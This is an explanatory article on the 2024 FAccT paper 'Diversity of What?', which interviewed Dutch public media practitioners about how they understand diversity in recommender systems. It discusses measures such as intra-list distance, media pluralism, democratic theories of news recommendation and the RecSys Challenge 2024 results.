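# "Diversity of What?": a 2024 study of how Dutch public media practitioners understand diversity in recommender systems

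## The question the study asked and how it was carried out

*Diversity of What? On the Different Conceptualizations of Diversity in Recommender Systems* is a paper by Sanne Vrijenhoek, Savvina Daniil, Jorden Sandel and Laura Hollink. It appeared in June 2024 in the proceedings of the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Rio de Janeiro. The researchers interviewed twelve people at three Dutch public service media organisations and found that the interviewees meant many different things by a "diverse" recommendation. The paper concludes that a standard definition is unlikely, and that each organisation should work out and communicate what diversity means in its own system.

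Public service media are organisations with public funding or a public mandate that provide information and culture. "Diversity of What?" includes a library among them, along with a broadcaster and a news organisation. Among the authors, Vrijenhoek and Sandel worked at the University of Amsterdam, while Daniil and Hollink worked at Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica, a research institute for mathematics and computer science in the same city.

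### Recommender systems and "more of the same"

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items, such as articles, programmes or books, for a user. Vrijenhoek's doctoral dissertation, *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations* (2026), describes the task as ordering candidate items so that users find something of interest as high up the list as possible. Some recommendations are the same for everybody, like a box of related stories under a news article. Personalised recommendations differ from user to user and traditionally use one of two methods. Content-based recommendation selects items similar to what the user has read or watched before. Collaborative filtering ranks an item higher if it is popular among people whose behaviour resembles the user's. Many newer systems combine the two.

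Either way, the developers have to choose what the system should maximise. They commonly choose predicted interest, usually the chance of a click, which could narrow what people get. If a reader clicks on two football articles one morning, the system treats the clicks as evidence of taste and ranks football higher the next day. The reader then has more football to click on and less of everything else, and the new clicks are used in the next round of training. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, define this feedback loop as a process in which people's choices supply the training data and the system's output influences their later choices.

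Vrijenhoek and colleagues present "more of the same" as an assumption behind much diversity research, which seems right because the evidence for it is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues simulated the feedback loop with data on Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening, retraining the recommender at intervals. Individual consumption became less diverse over time with every model they tried. But at the end of the simulations, people who followed recommendations more often could appear to have more varied consumption than people who followed them less. How often people followed recommendations mostly changed the starting level of diversity and had little effect on whether it then rose or fell. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from how the simulation models people's own choices, which lean heavily towards popular items and things they have bought or played before.

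Neither dataset concerns news. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), which studied a news site, found that readers spread their clicks slightly more widely across the site's sections under personalisation. The effect was small, and the paper cautions that stronger effects may only appear over longer periods.

Avoiding monotony is only one reason for wanting diverse recommendations. Vrijenhoek and colleagues also mention a business case (variety may keep users satisfied and loyal, although researchers have found this hard to show), the fear of "filter bubbles" in which people see only what confirms their beliefs, and the poor representation of some social groups in the data algorithms learn from. These are different problems, since a list of articles on five unrelated topics would relieve monotony but might do nothing about filter bubbles or poor representation.

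### What different fields mean by diversity

In recommender research, diversity is usually the opposite of similarity: a list is diverse if its items differ enough from one another. The usual measure is intra-list distance, the average dissimilarity between all pairs of items in the list. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, call it arguably the most frequently used objective for diversity, and *Informfully Recommenders* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for diversity-aware recommendation, still lists it among the most prominent measures. Vrijenhoek gives the formula as

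$$\mathrm{div}(R \mid u) = \frac{2}{|R|\,(|R|-1)} \sum_{k<l} d(i_k, i_l)$$

Here *R* is the list recommended to user *u*, |*R*| is the number of items in it, and *d*(*i<sub>k</sub>*, *i<sub>l</sub>*) is the distance between two of those items, which grows as they become less alike. The condition *k* < *l* makes the sum count each pair once. A list of |*R*| items has |*R*|(|*R*| − 1)/2 pairs, so the fraction in front turns the sum into an average. For a list of five items, the formula adds ten distances and divides by ten.

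The score depends on how *d* is defined, which the formula leaves open. News researchers often compute *d* from the words in the articles. *From Atom to Community* (2026) uses the straight-line distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that encode what an item is about. *d* could also compare political viewpoints or the authors' ages. For five columns on five different subjects by five columnists who agree about politics, the formula would correctly give the highest possible score if *d* compares subjects, and a score near zero if it compares political viewpoints.

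The formula also has no threshold for how much difference is enough, and Vrijenhoek notes that people tend to assume a higher score is better. The calculation uses only the items in the current list, so it leaves out the day's events, the rest of the catalogue and what the user has already seen.

Even with an agreed measure of distance, an odd selection of articles can have a high average distance. Suppose each article has a position on a line from 0 to 1, and the distance between two articles is the gap between their positions. Four evenly spaced articles (at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1) have an average distance of about 0.56. Two articles at 0 and two at 1 have a higher average, about 0.67, although the list contains two pairs of duplicates and nothing from the middle. Ohsaka and Togashi proved that this can happen in general, and found in experiments on film and product data that maximising intra-list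 distance readily picks items that are similar or even identical. Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite a 2023 user study by Mathias Jesse, Christine Bauer and Dietmar Jannach, which found that a related measure, intra-list similarity, can be a good proxy for perceived diversity, but that the details of its implementation matter and need checking in each domain.

Media scholars, by contrast, treat diversity as close to pluralism and ask whether the news contains a plurality of sources, voices and opinions. They also distinguish supply diversity, the diversity of what the media offer, from exposure diversity, the diversity of what audiences consume. A site may publish a wide range of views while each of its readers sees only a few of them. *The Unified Framework of Media Diversity* (Loecherbach, Moeller and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 206 journal articles from communication science, law and computer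 science. Of these, 142 covered only supply, 40 only exposure and 16 both.

The same review shows how loosely researchers use the word. Among the studies that mentioned diversity or pluralism, only 54.4% of the empirical ones gave a definition, compared with 78.2% of the theoretical ones. Legal scholars mostly wrote "pluralism" where communication scholars wrote "diversity", often with the same meaning. Computational papers commonly defined diversity by the procedure for measuring it, which doesn't explain why a high score would be desirable.

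Media scholars also disagree about what a diverse supply would look like. Vrijenhoek and colleagues use the media scholar Jan van Cuilenburg's distinction between reflection, where media content should mirror the proportions found in society, and openness, where all people and ideas should get equal attention. If 5% of the population supports a movement and nine rival movements share the rest, the first movement would get 5% of the coverage under reflection and 10% under openness, so no selection could satisfy both.

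A third usage ties diversity to social power. In *Diversity and Inclusion Metrics in Subset Selection*, Mitchell, Baker and colleagues (2020) studied how to choose a set of items from a larger pool, a problem that includes recommendation. They call variety of any kind "heterogeneity". They use "diversity" for how a set represents people with respect to differences in social and political power, such as those of gender and race, and a set is more diverse the closer it comes to a target distribution over such characteristics. Five novels in five genres, all by men from the same social background, would be heterogeneous in genre but score poorly on diversity if the target were a balance of men and women. This definition narrows the choice of relevant differences, which intra-list distance leaves open, but somebody still has to judge what the target should be. Mitchell and colleagues want domain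 experts and a broad set of users to take part in that decision.

*Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity from normative diversity. Descriptive diversity covers general-purpose measures of variety, such as intra-list distance. Normative diversity is judged by whether it serves a social purpose, such as including different voices in a democracy.

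These differences between disciplines come from the literature that Vrijenhoek and colleagues reviewed and from related work. Their interviews instead provide evidence about how much practitioners differ from one another when they have a system to build.

### The interviews

Researchers had interviewed media practitioners about recommender systems before. Jannick Kirk Sørensen spoke to staff at nine European public service media organisations for a 2019 paper, and Mariella Bastian and colleagues spoke to staff at two newspapers for a 2021 paper. Interviewees in both studies thought diversity was important, but it was one of several subjects covered. Vrijenhoek and colleagues focused on diversity. They asked Dutch public media practitioners what goals their organisations pursue with recommendations, which aspects of items or people they consider relevant to diversity (such as topic or an author's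 background), and what tactics they would use to make a selection diverse. Vrijenhoek said on the podcast Recsperts that the study was motivated by a mismatch between how academics, herself included, had been reasoning from democratic theory and how things might work in practice.

"Diversity of What?" does not name the three organisations. The researchers chose a broadcaster, a news organisation and a library because all three select and spread information and ideas for the public, and because they expected such organisations to have a fairly settled notion of diversity and more in common with each other than with, for example, a commercial music service. Differences among the answers are therefore more informative than they would be in a mixed sample, since a wider group would probably disagree at least as much. However, the expected overlap was the researchers' own judgement, and they interviewed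 no commercial company for comparison. Each organisation was developing a recommender system or considering one at the time, so the interviewees faced decisions about such systems in their daily work.

The interviews took place in person at the interviewees' offices between December 2022 and March 2023. The researchers used snowball sampling, starting with contacts at each organisation and asking each interviewee to suggest colleagues, especially in roles not yet covered. They interviewed six people at the broadcaster, four at the library and two at the news organisation. Four had business roles, two worked in curation, three were product owners (responsible for what a digital product should do) and three developed technology. The researchers acknowledge that they could not find someone in every role at every organisation. To protect anonymity, the paper identifies each person only by organisation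 and number, so readers can compare organisations but cannot check whether, for instance, developers think differently from curators.

Each interview had four parts. Participants first described themselves and their role. They then talked about diversity in general and its place in their organisation's mission. In the third part, they described what they knew of the organisation's recommender systems, existing or planned. This let the researchers check that participants were well enough informed, and it prepared participants for the last part. There, the researchers asked about diversity in those systems, covering both the existing situation and the ideal one.

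This final part included a small exercise in which participants played the recommender system. The researchers prepared fifteen items for each organisation, based on its actual or potential catalogue, and asked each participant to make a diverse selection of five while thinking aloud. Every item came with a title, a summary and a cover photo. Books also had an author's name and keywords, programmes had details of the series they belonged to, and news items had a time of publication and their opening paragraphs. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions vague and supplied no profile of the user who would receive the selection. If a participant asked for clarification, such as who the recommendation was for, the researchers treated the question as a sign of what that person thought relevant. They were much more interested in the considerations participants voiced than in the five items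 they chose.

Because of this vagueness, one participant may have pictured a particular reader and another the general public, in which case they were answering different questions. The items also varied between sessions at the broadcaster, where the researchers combined a fixed set of older programmes with whatever was popular that day, so those sessions are not fully comparable. At the news organisation they used items from a fixed date a few months earlier, which solved that problem, but participants might have forgotten the context or confused it with current events.

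Vrijenhoek and Daniil coded the interviews, labelling passages by theme. They drew the labels from the material, guided by the three questions about goals, aspects and tactics. They built their first labels from half of the interviews and merged them into one scheme. Each then annotated the interviews she had not yet seen, adding labels where the scheme had gaps. As a check, both coded the same interview independently and compared the results. The authors say this helped ensure "practical consensus", but they do not give a numerical agreement score. After the first draft, they sent participants the quotations attributed to them and invited corrections.

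The choice of the fifteen items influenced the answers. If the set had contained nothing about politics, participants would have been less likely to bring politics up. The researchers tried to compensate by asking at the end whether any type of content was missing, but they accept that their own idea of diversity shaped the set. Participants may also have repeated what people commonly say about diversity, or kept to what seemed technically feasible. For these reasons, "Diversity of What?" draws no conclusions about which aspects matter most, and the number of people who mentioned an aspect should not be read as a ranking.

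The sample is small and fairly uniform. Of the twelve participants, nine were men and eleven were white. The researchers say this reflects who works on recommender systems in the Netherlands, but add that people are less acutely aware of the needs of groups they do not belong to. The setting also matters, because Dutch public media have a tradition of representing different groups in society. Many interviewees stressed that they did not speak for everyone in their organisation. Some were partly familiar with the researchers' earlier work, which made conversation easier and may have coloured a few answers.

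"Diversity of What?" presents its study as a description of "what is". According to the paper, an account of "what should be" would need participants from different backgrounds and perspectives.

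## What the practitioners meant by diversity: goals, aspects and tactics

Vrijenhoek and colleagues sorted the interviewees' answers into goals, aspects and tactics. A goal is what an organisation wants its recommendations to achieve, such as informing everyone. An aspect is a way items or people can differ, such as topic or age. A tactic is a way of making a selection diverse, such as choosing items that differ from one another.

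Suppose a library's goal is for teenagers to recognise themselves in its books. The aspect could be the age of the main characters, and the tactic would be to pick books whose characters are about as old as the reader. Another library, whose goal is for teenagers to learn about other people's lives, could use the same aspect with the opposite tactic and recommend novels about pensioners.

### Goals

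Nine of the twelve interviewees mentioned the difference between public and commercial organisations. Each of their three employers had a goal that followed from its own mission, and none built recommender systems mainly to sell advertising or collect clicks.

The news organisation wants to reach as many people as possible and help them be well informed. Its two interviewees (N1 and N2) said that journalistic quality comes before personal interest. Everyone who opens the app first sees a front page put together by editors. Below each article, a recommender fills a "more like this" box. The box is the same for all readers, and editors can add to it or switch it off. The organisation was also developing a personalised recommender to show people "important news they have missed", as N1 put it.

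Diversity was not an explicit part of these systems. Staff at the news organisation instead consider it when they choose which events to cover, who reports on them and which perspectives an article includes. N1 therefore expected the articles to be diverse before any algorithm selected from them. Vrijenhoek gives this approach some support in her dissertation, pointing out that recommendations can never be more diverse than the pool they are drawn from. They can easily be less diverse, though. If a site has balanced articles on forty subjects but recommends five about the same court case, the reader gets only one subject, however balanced each article is.

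The news organisation did see uses for personalisation. N2 suggested offering the news as text, video or audio, or in language that suits the reader's level. Two people could then get the same information in different forms, which is a better fit for the goal of informing everyone than giving them different news would be.

The broadcaster also wants to be "for and from everyone", but it interprets this differently. It is an umbrella organisation for smaller broadcasters that each represent a section of Dutch society. The smaller broadcasters propose and make the programmes, but the umbrella organisation can request a type of programme if it thinks a perspective is missing. It wants viewers to recognise themselves in what it offers, and also to get to know people unlike them and ideas unlike their own. Interviewee B2 described the second aim as showing people something slightly different from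 what they believe.

At the time of the interviews, people still selected most of what appeared on the broadcaster's platform. The algorithmic sections, fairly low on the landing page, weighed a viewer's past behaviour against a "public value score". The broadcaster calculated this score from a daily survey, in which it asked users whether programmes they had recently watched included, for example, certain population groups or multiple perspectives. The score therefore depended on what viewers noticed. It also combined different qualities into one number, so a programme with a varied cast and a single point of view could score about the same as a debate among very similar people.

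Interviewee B6 described some confusion inside the broadcaster about the word "diversity". B6 associated it with personalisation, saying "we don't want people to all get the same thing recommended". Pluralism, for B6, meant looking at a topic from different perspectives, and B6 thought that colleagues tended to mix the two. A system can provide one without the other. If it recommends a cookery programme to one viewer and a thriller to another, it personalises their recommendations without showing either of them different perspectives on a topic. Recommending the same five documentaries on euthanasia to every viewer, each arguing a different position, would provide pluralism without personalisation. Two colleagues who both ask for "more diversity" could therefore want different systems.

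The library holds every book published in or about the Netherlands and coordinates 138 other public libraries. According to L4, it wants more people to read and people to read more. The recommender in its mobile app was not helping much because users could not find books that interested them, partly due to how the library had organised its metadata (the descriptive information about each book). The library also wants to correct historical bias in its collections so that every citizen can take part in society. These goals could conflict. Recommending well-known thrillers might get people reading, but it would not reduce the bias if the best-known thrillers come from the same kinds of authors as before.

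### Aspects

An appendix table marks which interviewees mentioned each aspect and tactic, but it differs from the running text in a few places. For instance, the text lists B3 and B4 as people who might give priority to expensive productions, while the table marks only B4. The counts below come from the table and record only mentions, so they do not rank the aspects or tactics by importance.

The set-up of the think-aloud exercise may also have influenced the counts. All four library interviewees mentioned the people who create items, while neither person at the news organisation did, but this could be because the library's items came with an author's name and the news items did not. Half of the interviewees worked at the broadcaster, so its concerns have a large effect on the totals. For example, six of the seven people who mentioned religion worked there.

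**Item aspects** are properties of the article, programme or book. All twelve interviewees mentioned topic, and eleven mentioned category or genre. They wanted a balance of both to keep users engaged. Topic also dominates research on diversity in news recommendation, according to *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* (2025). Ten interviewees mentioned the place an item is about. N2, for example, wanted rural areas covered as well as cities.

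Other item aspects concern style, such as complexity, language, medium and the time an item takes to read or watch. Many of these relate to characteristics of the user. For example, a difficult text needs a skilled reader. *How public datasets constrain the development of diversity-aware news recommender systems* discusses style in terms of the public debate a recommender should encourage. A recommender meant to promote tolerance, for instance, might pick respectful discussions between opponents. In the interviews, only B5 mentioned sentiment, and the practitioners were more concerned with whether people could follow the content than with its tone.

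Interviewees disagreed about popularity and quality. L4 and B1 thought the system should recommend popular items because they are probably what people are looking for. N2 knew that a sensationalist article in the exercise would have attracted more clicks than a serious one, but said the journalists' selection takes precedence. B6 saw little need to promote a popular programme that would be on the website anyway. Ten interviewees have a mark for popularity, which does not show whether they wanted more or less of it. On quality, some at the library were content for people to read only comics and manga, while others wanted to steer them towards more literary books.

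**Human aspects** are properties of people, such as age, religion, gender identity or viewpoint. Vrijenhoek and colleagues distinguish three roles. Users receive the recommendations, and only they have a history and preferences in the system. Creators make the items. Subjects appear in the items or are their topic, like a talk show guest or the hero of a novel. They may speak for themselves or only be described by others.

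The same aspect can apply to all three roles. A 30-year-old may write a novel about an 80-year-old that a library recommends to a 15-year-old, and a request for "diversity in age" could refer to any of the three ages. The table has one row for age, with seven marks, and does not show whose age each interviewee meant. A subject's role within the item also matters. Vrijenhoek warns that counting how often minority groups appear in the news is not enough, because an article may mention them negatively or only from someone else's perspective.

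Interviewees often used culture, ethnicity, nationality and sometimes religion interchangeably. When B5 talked about representing different groups in society, they mentioned ethnic minorities, "more black and white" and foreign languages together. L2 did not know the background of a book's character and turned to the author's American nationality. Choosing books by one of these properties can give different results from choosing by another. An American novel adds a foreign nationality to a list of Dutch books, but L1 noted that white American men had written much of the library's catalogue, so it might add little that the collection lacked. The table nevertheless has separate rows for cultural background (six marks), ethnicity (four) and nationality (eight). Because interviewees often mixed these terms, the boundaries between the counts cannot be very firm.

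Practitioners also often mixed up viewpoint, which had ten marks, with culture. B2 described diversity as "multiple colors, multiple opinions, multiple cultures, multiple points of view about something". The researchers separated the two, using viewpoint to mean a person's perspective on events, because people from the same culture can disagree about politics and people from different cultures can agree.

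Many human aspects are also hard to measure. The three organisations had text about their items, but often only the names of the people involved. Software can guess ethnicity or gender from names, but the guesses are often wrong. Vrijenhoek notes that studies of gender classification typically allow only two categories and so misclassify transgender people. B3 thought adding data might be possible in some cases. The organisation would then have to build a dataset of sensitive characteristics of authors, guests or politicians. To help users recognise themselves or show them people unlike themselves, it would need similar data about the users.

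European law makes this harder. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025) explains that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits, with exceptions, processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions or religious beliefs, or that concern health or sexual orientation. These categories include several of the aspects interviewees mentioned. The prohibition would also cover a record of a reader's political opinions kept in order to recommend opposing ones.

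*Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (2024) describes a similar problem at the dating app Breeze. To prevent ethnic discrimination in its matches, Breeze would have to measure it, which requires data on ethnicity that the GDPR in principle forbids it to use. Explicit consent is one exception, but some users will refuse, and those who agree may not be representative. A broadcaster that asked viewers about their background would probably have the same problem.

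Vrijenhoek thinks that non-technical solutions, such as giving communities a meaningful choice between algorithms and a say in their design, may work much better here. Readers who can choose what they see do not need a system that infers their ethnicity, but this only helps those who use the choice.

**World aspects** are current events and society, including its biases and distribution of power. A recommender cannot control these, but they affect what people write or film and what users want or need to know. Both interviewees at the news organisation and two at the broadcaster mentioned current events, but nobody at the library did. L1's concern about the library's authors belongs under society, because the catalogue reflects who has been able to publish and find readers.

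### Tactics

The first tactic is to recommend items that are each diverse in themselves. B2 gave the example of a travel series in which viewers see several worlds, and B4 mentioned political programmes with guests from most of the major parties. The table has five marks for this tactic, none from the library. The tactic works only if the catalogue contains such items.

Difference between items is closer to the usual technical definition of diversity. B2, for instance, wanted a balance of entertainment and information. The table lists eleven interviewees for this tactic, but the text lists only ten, omitting B1.

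Some interviewees kept one aspect the same and varied another. L1 selected five books about LGBTQ lives in different cultures and periods, and B5 suggested a row of programmes with different opinions on one pressing topic. L2 found it hard to combine several aspects in five items, since a list that varies in genre may still have similar authors. B4 proposed making the selection as diverse as possible, with items on different topics that each contain several perspectives.

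A selection can also be diverse by being similar to the user or different from them. Similarity counts as diversity when it gives people something that suits them and that a standard selection would miss. L2 wanted readers to recognise themselves in an author or character, for example in age, physical ability or sexual orientation. N1 said that helping people who have difficulty reading was "in a way" a diversity topic. Difference means going beyond the user's current interests, and B5 wanted to broaden people's horizons in this way. Ten interviewees have a mark for similarity and six for difference, including five who have both.

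Recognition and broadening conflict only if they concern the same aspect of the same item. Vrijenhoek later described the two goals as high and low similarity to the user, and observed that the interviewees had many more aspects in mind than topic and complexity. A recommender could therefore choose an item that matches the viewer on one aspect and differs on another. For example, it might show an elderly villager a portrait of another elderly villager who votes for a different party.

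The last tactic compares the selection with the world. A selection meant to resemble the world might cover the day's most important news, as N2 suggested, or represent political parties roughly in proportion to their share of government, as B4 did. One meant to differ from the world would counter existing power relations by giving attention to minority cultures, political outsiders or, in L4's example, themes that are rare in the catalogue. By this reasoning, a single item can be diverse whatever else is in the list. The table has six marks for this tactic but combines both approaches in one row, so it doesn't show how many people wanted each.

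The tactics can lead to very different recommendations. In an invented example, a news site has twelve articles and recommends two to a dairy farmer, who mostly reads about farming and opposes a plan to limit livestock. The main news that day is the government's budget and a hospital strike.

| Tactic | Articles selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Difference within an item | Farmers, ecologists and a minister debate the livestock plan; tenants, landlords and builders discuss rents | Each article has several perspectives |
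| Difference between items | A report on the cup final; a recipe for pea soup | The categories have little in common |
| Similarity to the user | Farmers explain why they oppose the plan; a young couple takes over a dairy farm | The reader can recognise their own life and views |
| Difference from the user | Ecologists explain why they support the plan; villagers want a pig farm closed | The subject is familiar but the viewpoint is not |
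| Similarity to the world | The budget; the hospital strike | These are the day's main stories |
| Difference from the world | Deaf actors start a theatre company; poets in Rotterdam write in Papiamento, a Caribbean language | The news rarely covers these people |

All six pairs are diverse by one of the interviewees' tactics, and they share no articles. An intra-list distance based on topic would give a high score to the pair about football and soup, but low scores to the two pairs about farming and the pair about the arts.

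In practice the tactics would overlap more. If the farmer can hear, the article about deaf actors is different from both the world and the user. For a deaf reader, it would be different from the world but similar to the user. Vrijenhoek and colleagues found that interviewees often left such assumptions about the user unstated. Four of them treated LGBTQ-themed items as diverse in themselves, and N2 thought similarly about subjects outside the Randstad, the dominant urban area of the Netherlands. The LGBTQ-themed items only broaden a user's horizons if the user is straight, and N2's subjects only do so if the user lives in the Randstad.

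## Why the authors think no standard definition will be reached

The argument that Vrijenhoek and colleagues make against expecting a standard definition runs roughly as follows:

1. Even organisations with similar missions mean different things by diversity.
2. More diversity is not always better, because people want some aspects to stay fixed while others vary.
3. Calling a selection "diverse enough" requires something to compare it with, and choosing the comparison is a value judgement.
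4. An organisation therefore has to discuss and state its choice before anyone models it. Otherwise the data that happen to be available will make the choice by default.

The interviews provide the evidence that organisations differ and that people want to keep some aspects fixed. The claims about value judgements rest more on media and democratic theory.

### An essentially contested concept

The researchers chose three organisations that they expected to agree more than most, but Vrijenhoek later put the number of dimensions of diversity in the interviews at 35. "Diversity of What?" suggests that diversity may be an "essentially contested concept", which means that people are unlikely ever to settle what it means. It leans towards this explanation over the possibility that people had rarely discussed the word with each other and would agree if they did.

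In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie compared two disputes about a painting. If one person thinks it is in oils and another thinks tempera, they agree on what the words mean, and an expert can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they probably also disagree about what a work of art is, and examining the paint won't help. Gallie thought that disputes about concepts such as art and democracy could continue indefinitely, even though each side has respectable arguments.

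His main illustration was an imaginary championship in which several teams play a game like skittles. The champions are the team that plays it best, but there are no points or judges. One team concentrates on speed, another on direction and another on spin, and each team's supporters insist that their own side are the true champions.

Gallie set five conditions for a concept of this kind. First, people use the concept to praise an achievement. Second, the achievement has several parts. Third, people can reasonably rank those parts in different orders. Fourth, what counts as the achievement can change unpredictably as circumstances change. Fifth, people who use the concept know that others use it differently, and they defend their own use.

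Diversity fits most of this description. Media organisations treat it as a merit, it has many aspects, people rank them differently, and the news changes every day. It is less clear that the interviewees were defending one use of the word against another. B6 knew that colleagues used it differently, but others often left their assumptions unstated.

Gallie recognised that an endless dispute may only show that people are using one word for two concepts, and that it would end if they separated them. The broadcaster's confusion between personalisation and pluralism could be such a case, and B6's colleagues might find little to argue about if each had its own name. Gallie's answer was that rivals are contesting the same concept if they all take their versions from a model whose authority they accept, such as an admired earlier team. It is hard to name such a model for diversity in recommender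 systems.

A single definition would fail if "diversity" has several meanings, but researchers could perhaps agree on a separate standard for each. Work on media pluralism suggests that this would settle only part of the disagreement. The media scholar Kari Karppinen, whom Vrijenhoek and colleagues cite, has described media pluralism as essentially contested. In *Journalism, Pluralism and Diversity*, Karppinen uses "diversity" for variety itself and "pluralism" for the view that variety is valuable. People value variety for different reasons, depending on what they think journalism is for. Two editors may agree on how to count the articles about each political party and still disagree about how many each party should get.

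### Why more is not always better

The interviewees often described cases in which they wanted less diversity, whereas recommender research has traditionally treated it as something to increase. An interviewee at the library wanted to recommend items that fit the time a reader is willing to spend. A reader with twenty minutes on a train would have little use for a 900-page novel, even if it made a list of short stories more varied in length. The news organisation only wanted to recommend articles of a certain quality, so it would not benefit from adding worse ones for variety.

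A score that rewards difference on every aspect at once would also penalize lists that keep one aspect constant and vary another, such as L1's and B5's.

This is a good argument against a standard that simply maximises difference, but it may not rule out a more careful one. Developers could first remove items that are too long or not good enough, then diversify what remains. Minimum quality is also arguably a condition for recommending anything, rather than a lower level of diversity. The goals of recognition and broadening are harder to accommodate, because high similarity to the reader would count as success for recognition but failure for broadening.

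### "Diverse enough" compared with what?

Participants often said that recommendations should be "diverse enough". To apply this, a system needs rules for which items count as different and how much difference is sufficient. Vrijenhoek and colleagues suggest that an outside source might help, such as the sizes of the parties in government or a statistics agency's figures on cultural groups. These figures show how large each group is, but people who accept them can still disagree about whether a group's share of the recommendations should match its size.

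Van Cuilenburg's contrast between reflection (proportional coverage) and openness (equal attention) is one such disagreement. As Karppinen explains, reflection tends to confirm existing power relations, because groups with little influence get little coverage. Openness to every idea makes it hard to justify leaving anything out, including claims that fall short of journalistic standards of truth.

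Karppinen also describes a finer division by the media scholar Denis McQuail, who treats equal access for all groups and openness to new ideas as separate ideals. A news site could give five established parties equal space, and so meet the ideal of equality at least among those parties, but fail on openness by ignoring a movement that started last month.

Democratic theory leads to a similar conflict. In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) asked what a news recommender should do according to different theories of democracy. Helberger developed liberal, participatory and deliberative models in detail and sketched a critical one. In *Recommenders with a mission*, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020) worked out what each model implies for the treatment of political viewpoints, among other things.

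Suppose that a country has two parties, one with 75% of the support and one with 25%, and that a site recommends twelve articles, each giving the views of one party. The models would divide the articles as follows:

| Model | What the recommender is for | How it treats political viewpoints | Articles for the large and small party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Helping people follow their own interests and make their own choices | No fixed balance; readers' interest decides | Depends on the readers |
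| Participatory | Giving citizens what they need to play an active part in society | In proportion to their support | 9 and 3 |
| Deliberative | Confronting people with other views so that they can debate them | Equally | 6 and 6 |
| Critical | Giving a platform to marginalised voices | Inversely to their support | 3 and 9 |

Because the two parties have unequal support, no division of the twelve articles satisfies more than one of the last three rows. The models also conflict on other points. Under the liberal model, readers may freely choose to read only celebrity news, but under the participatory model, citizens should take an interest in politics. Emotional articles that move people to act may suit a participatory recommender, while a deliberative one would favour a calm, impartial tone. Helberger concludes that there is "no gold standard" for democratic recommenders.

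Helberger imagines different recommenders for different needs. A broadcaster could limit the conflict by using proportional representation in one section of its website and highlighting minority views in another, but it would still have to decide which section to put at the top.

Turning these theories into numbers involves further choices. Helberger lists proportional representation under the participatory model in her overview of the models, but in the main text she contrasts participatory values with proportionality and says that a larger share for majority views would probably be acceptable under the liberal model. *Recommenders with a mission* uses the proportional reading, but someone else could reasonably take a different reading from the same article.

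This support is not entirely independent of the interview study, because Helberger works at the same institute as Vrijenhoek and co-wrote *Recommenders with a mission*. But the underlying theories are much older and come from many other scholars, so the group did not invent the conflict between them.

Vrijenhoek gave a simple example of the problem in an interview that the University of Amsterdam published in June 2026. A recommender could show readers all political parties equally, or it could give the most attention to the parties with the most votes. She thought there was a case for both. In her view, editors should work out what a diverse news offering looks like to them before the technical team starts building.

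### What happens when nobody chooses

Vrijenhoek and colleagues warn that, without such a decision, people may define diversity by whatever information they have or can easily count. A news site usually records the category of each article but not the viewpoints in it, so "diverse" may come to mean "from several categories" without anyone having argued that it should. *Media Diversity and the Politics of Criteria* (2017) similarly argues that, in media policy, the growth of research treating diversity as measurable shifts attention from political questions to narrower technocratic and market-driven ones.

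A competition in 2024 showed how much can depend on choices that nobody makes deliberately. The RecSys Challenge is an annual contest at the main academic conference on recommender systems. That year, 145 teams had to predict which articles readers of the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* would click on, using about 38 million records of what readers saw and clicked. Kruse, Polignano and colleagues (2024) report the results in *RecSys Challenge 2024*. They measured accuracy by how often a system ranked an article the reader clicked on above one the reader ignored, so guessing would score about 50%.

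The winning system scored 89.2% and the runner-up 88.2%. The organisers then had the systems pick five articles per user from the same 250 new ones. The winner took 42% of its recommendations from the news category and 5% from entertainment. The runner-up took 4% from news, 36% from entertainment and another third from music. A random selection contained 16% news. "News" was only one of the newspaper's categories (others included crime and personal finance), but the two systems would still have given readers very different selections of articles. The teams were trying to predict clicks, and the contest set no target for the share of news.

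Intra-list distance, the usual measure of diversity, would not have shown much of this. The winner scored 0.77 and the fifth-placed system 0.76, although half of the fifth-placed system's recommendations were automatically generated articles and the winner recommended none. A simple baseline that recommended the five most-clicked articles to everybody scored highest, at 0.84.

The top two systems had similar accuracy in the competition, but some of the data contained information about the future, such as how popular an article would become. When the teams tested their methods without it, the winner's accuracy fell to 77.0% and the runner-up's to 82.2%. The teams ran these tests differently, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap might be wider in a live system. The case still supports the argument that someone has to decide on the mix, because *Ekstra Bladet* wants both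 to inform and to entertain its readers, and its editors cannot learn from an accuracy score which system balances the two better.

### Objections to the argument

Vrijenhoek and colleagues accept that the variety in the interviews may partly reflect how people talk. Some participants were more talkative than others, some kept to a few examples, and some already had a more developed idea of diversity. The organisations were also at different stages in developing a strategy. Moreover, nearly everyone mentioned topic and category, which looks like the beginning of a common definition.

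People who mention the same aspect may want different things from it. Most interviewees wanted a balance of topics, while L1 kept to a single one. The disagreements about popularity and literary quality were also about what to recommend, and they would have remained even if participants had said more. A shared minimum, such as avoiding five articles on one subject, seems possible for many general-purpose lists, but it would leave out much of what the interviewees cared about, including whether readers could recognise themselves.

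A more serious weakness is that twelve interviews can show that views vary, but not that agreement is impossible. The researchers interviewed people individually and did not bring them together to see whether they could agree on a definition. "Diversity of What?" is fairly careful here and calls a standard definition "unlikely". In her dissertation, Vrijenhoek goes further and argues that standardisation is inherently at odds with diversity as a concept. The interviews alone can't support that claim, which depends on the argument from democratic theory that organisations with different missions have good reasons to want different things.

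Later work at *Ekstra Bladet* provides some evidence on both sides. Vrijenhoek compared three attempts to evaluate the newspaper's recommenders and found that they took completely different approaches. For example, one study measured how often readers saw political actors, while some staff in later workshops said that this was not their responsibility. But several people at the workshops had never spoken to colleagues from the other department before, and Vrijenhoek thinks that views might converge if such meetings were more frequent. This would help one newsroom reach its own definition, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues recommend, but it would not lead a tabloid and a library to the same definition.

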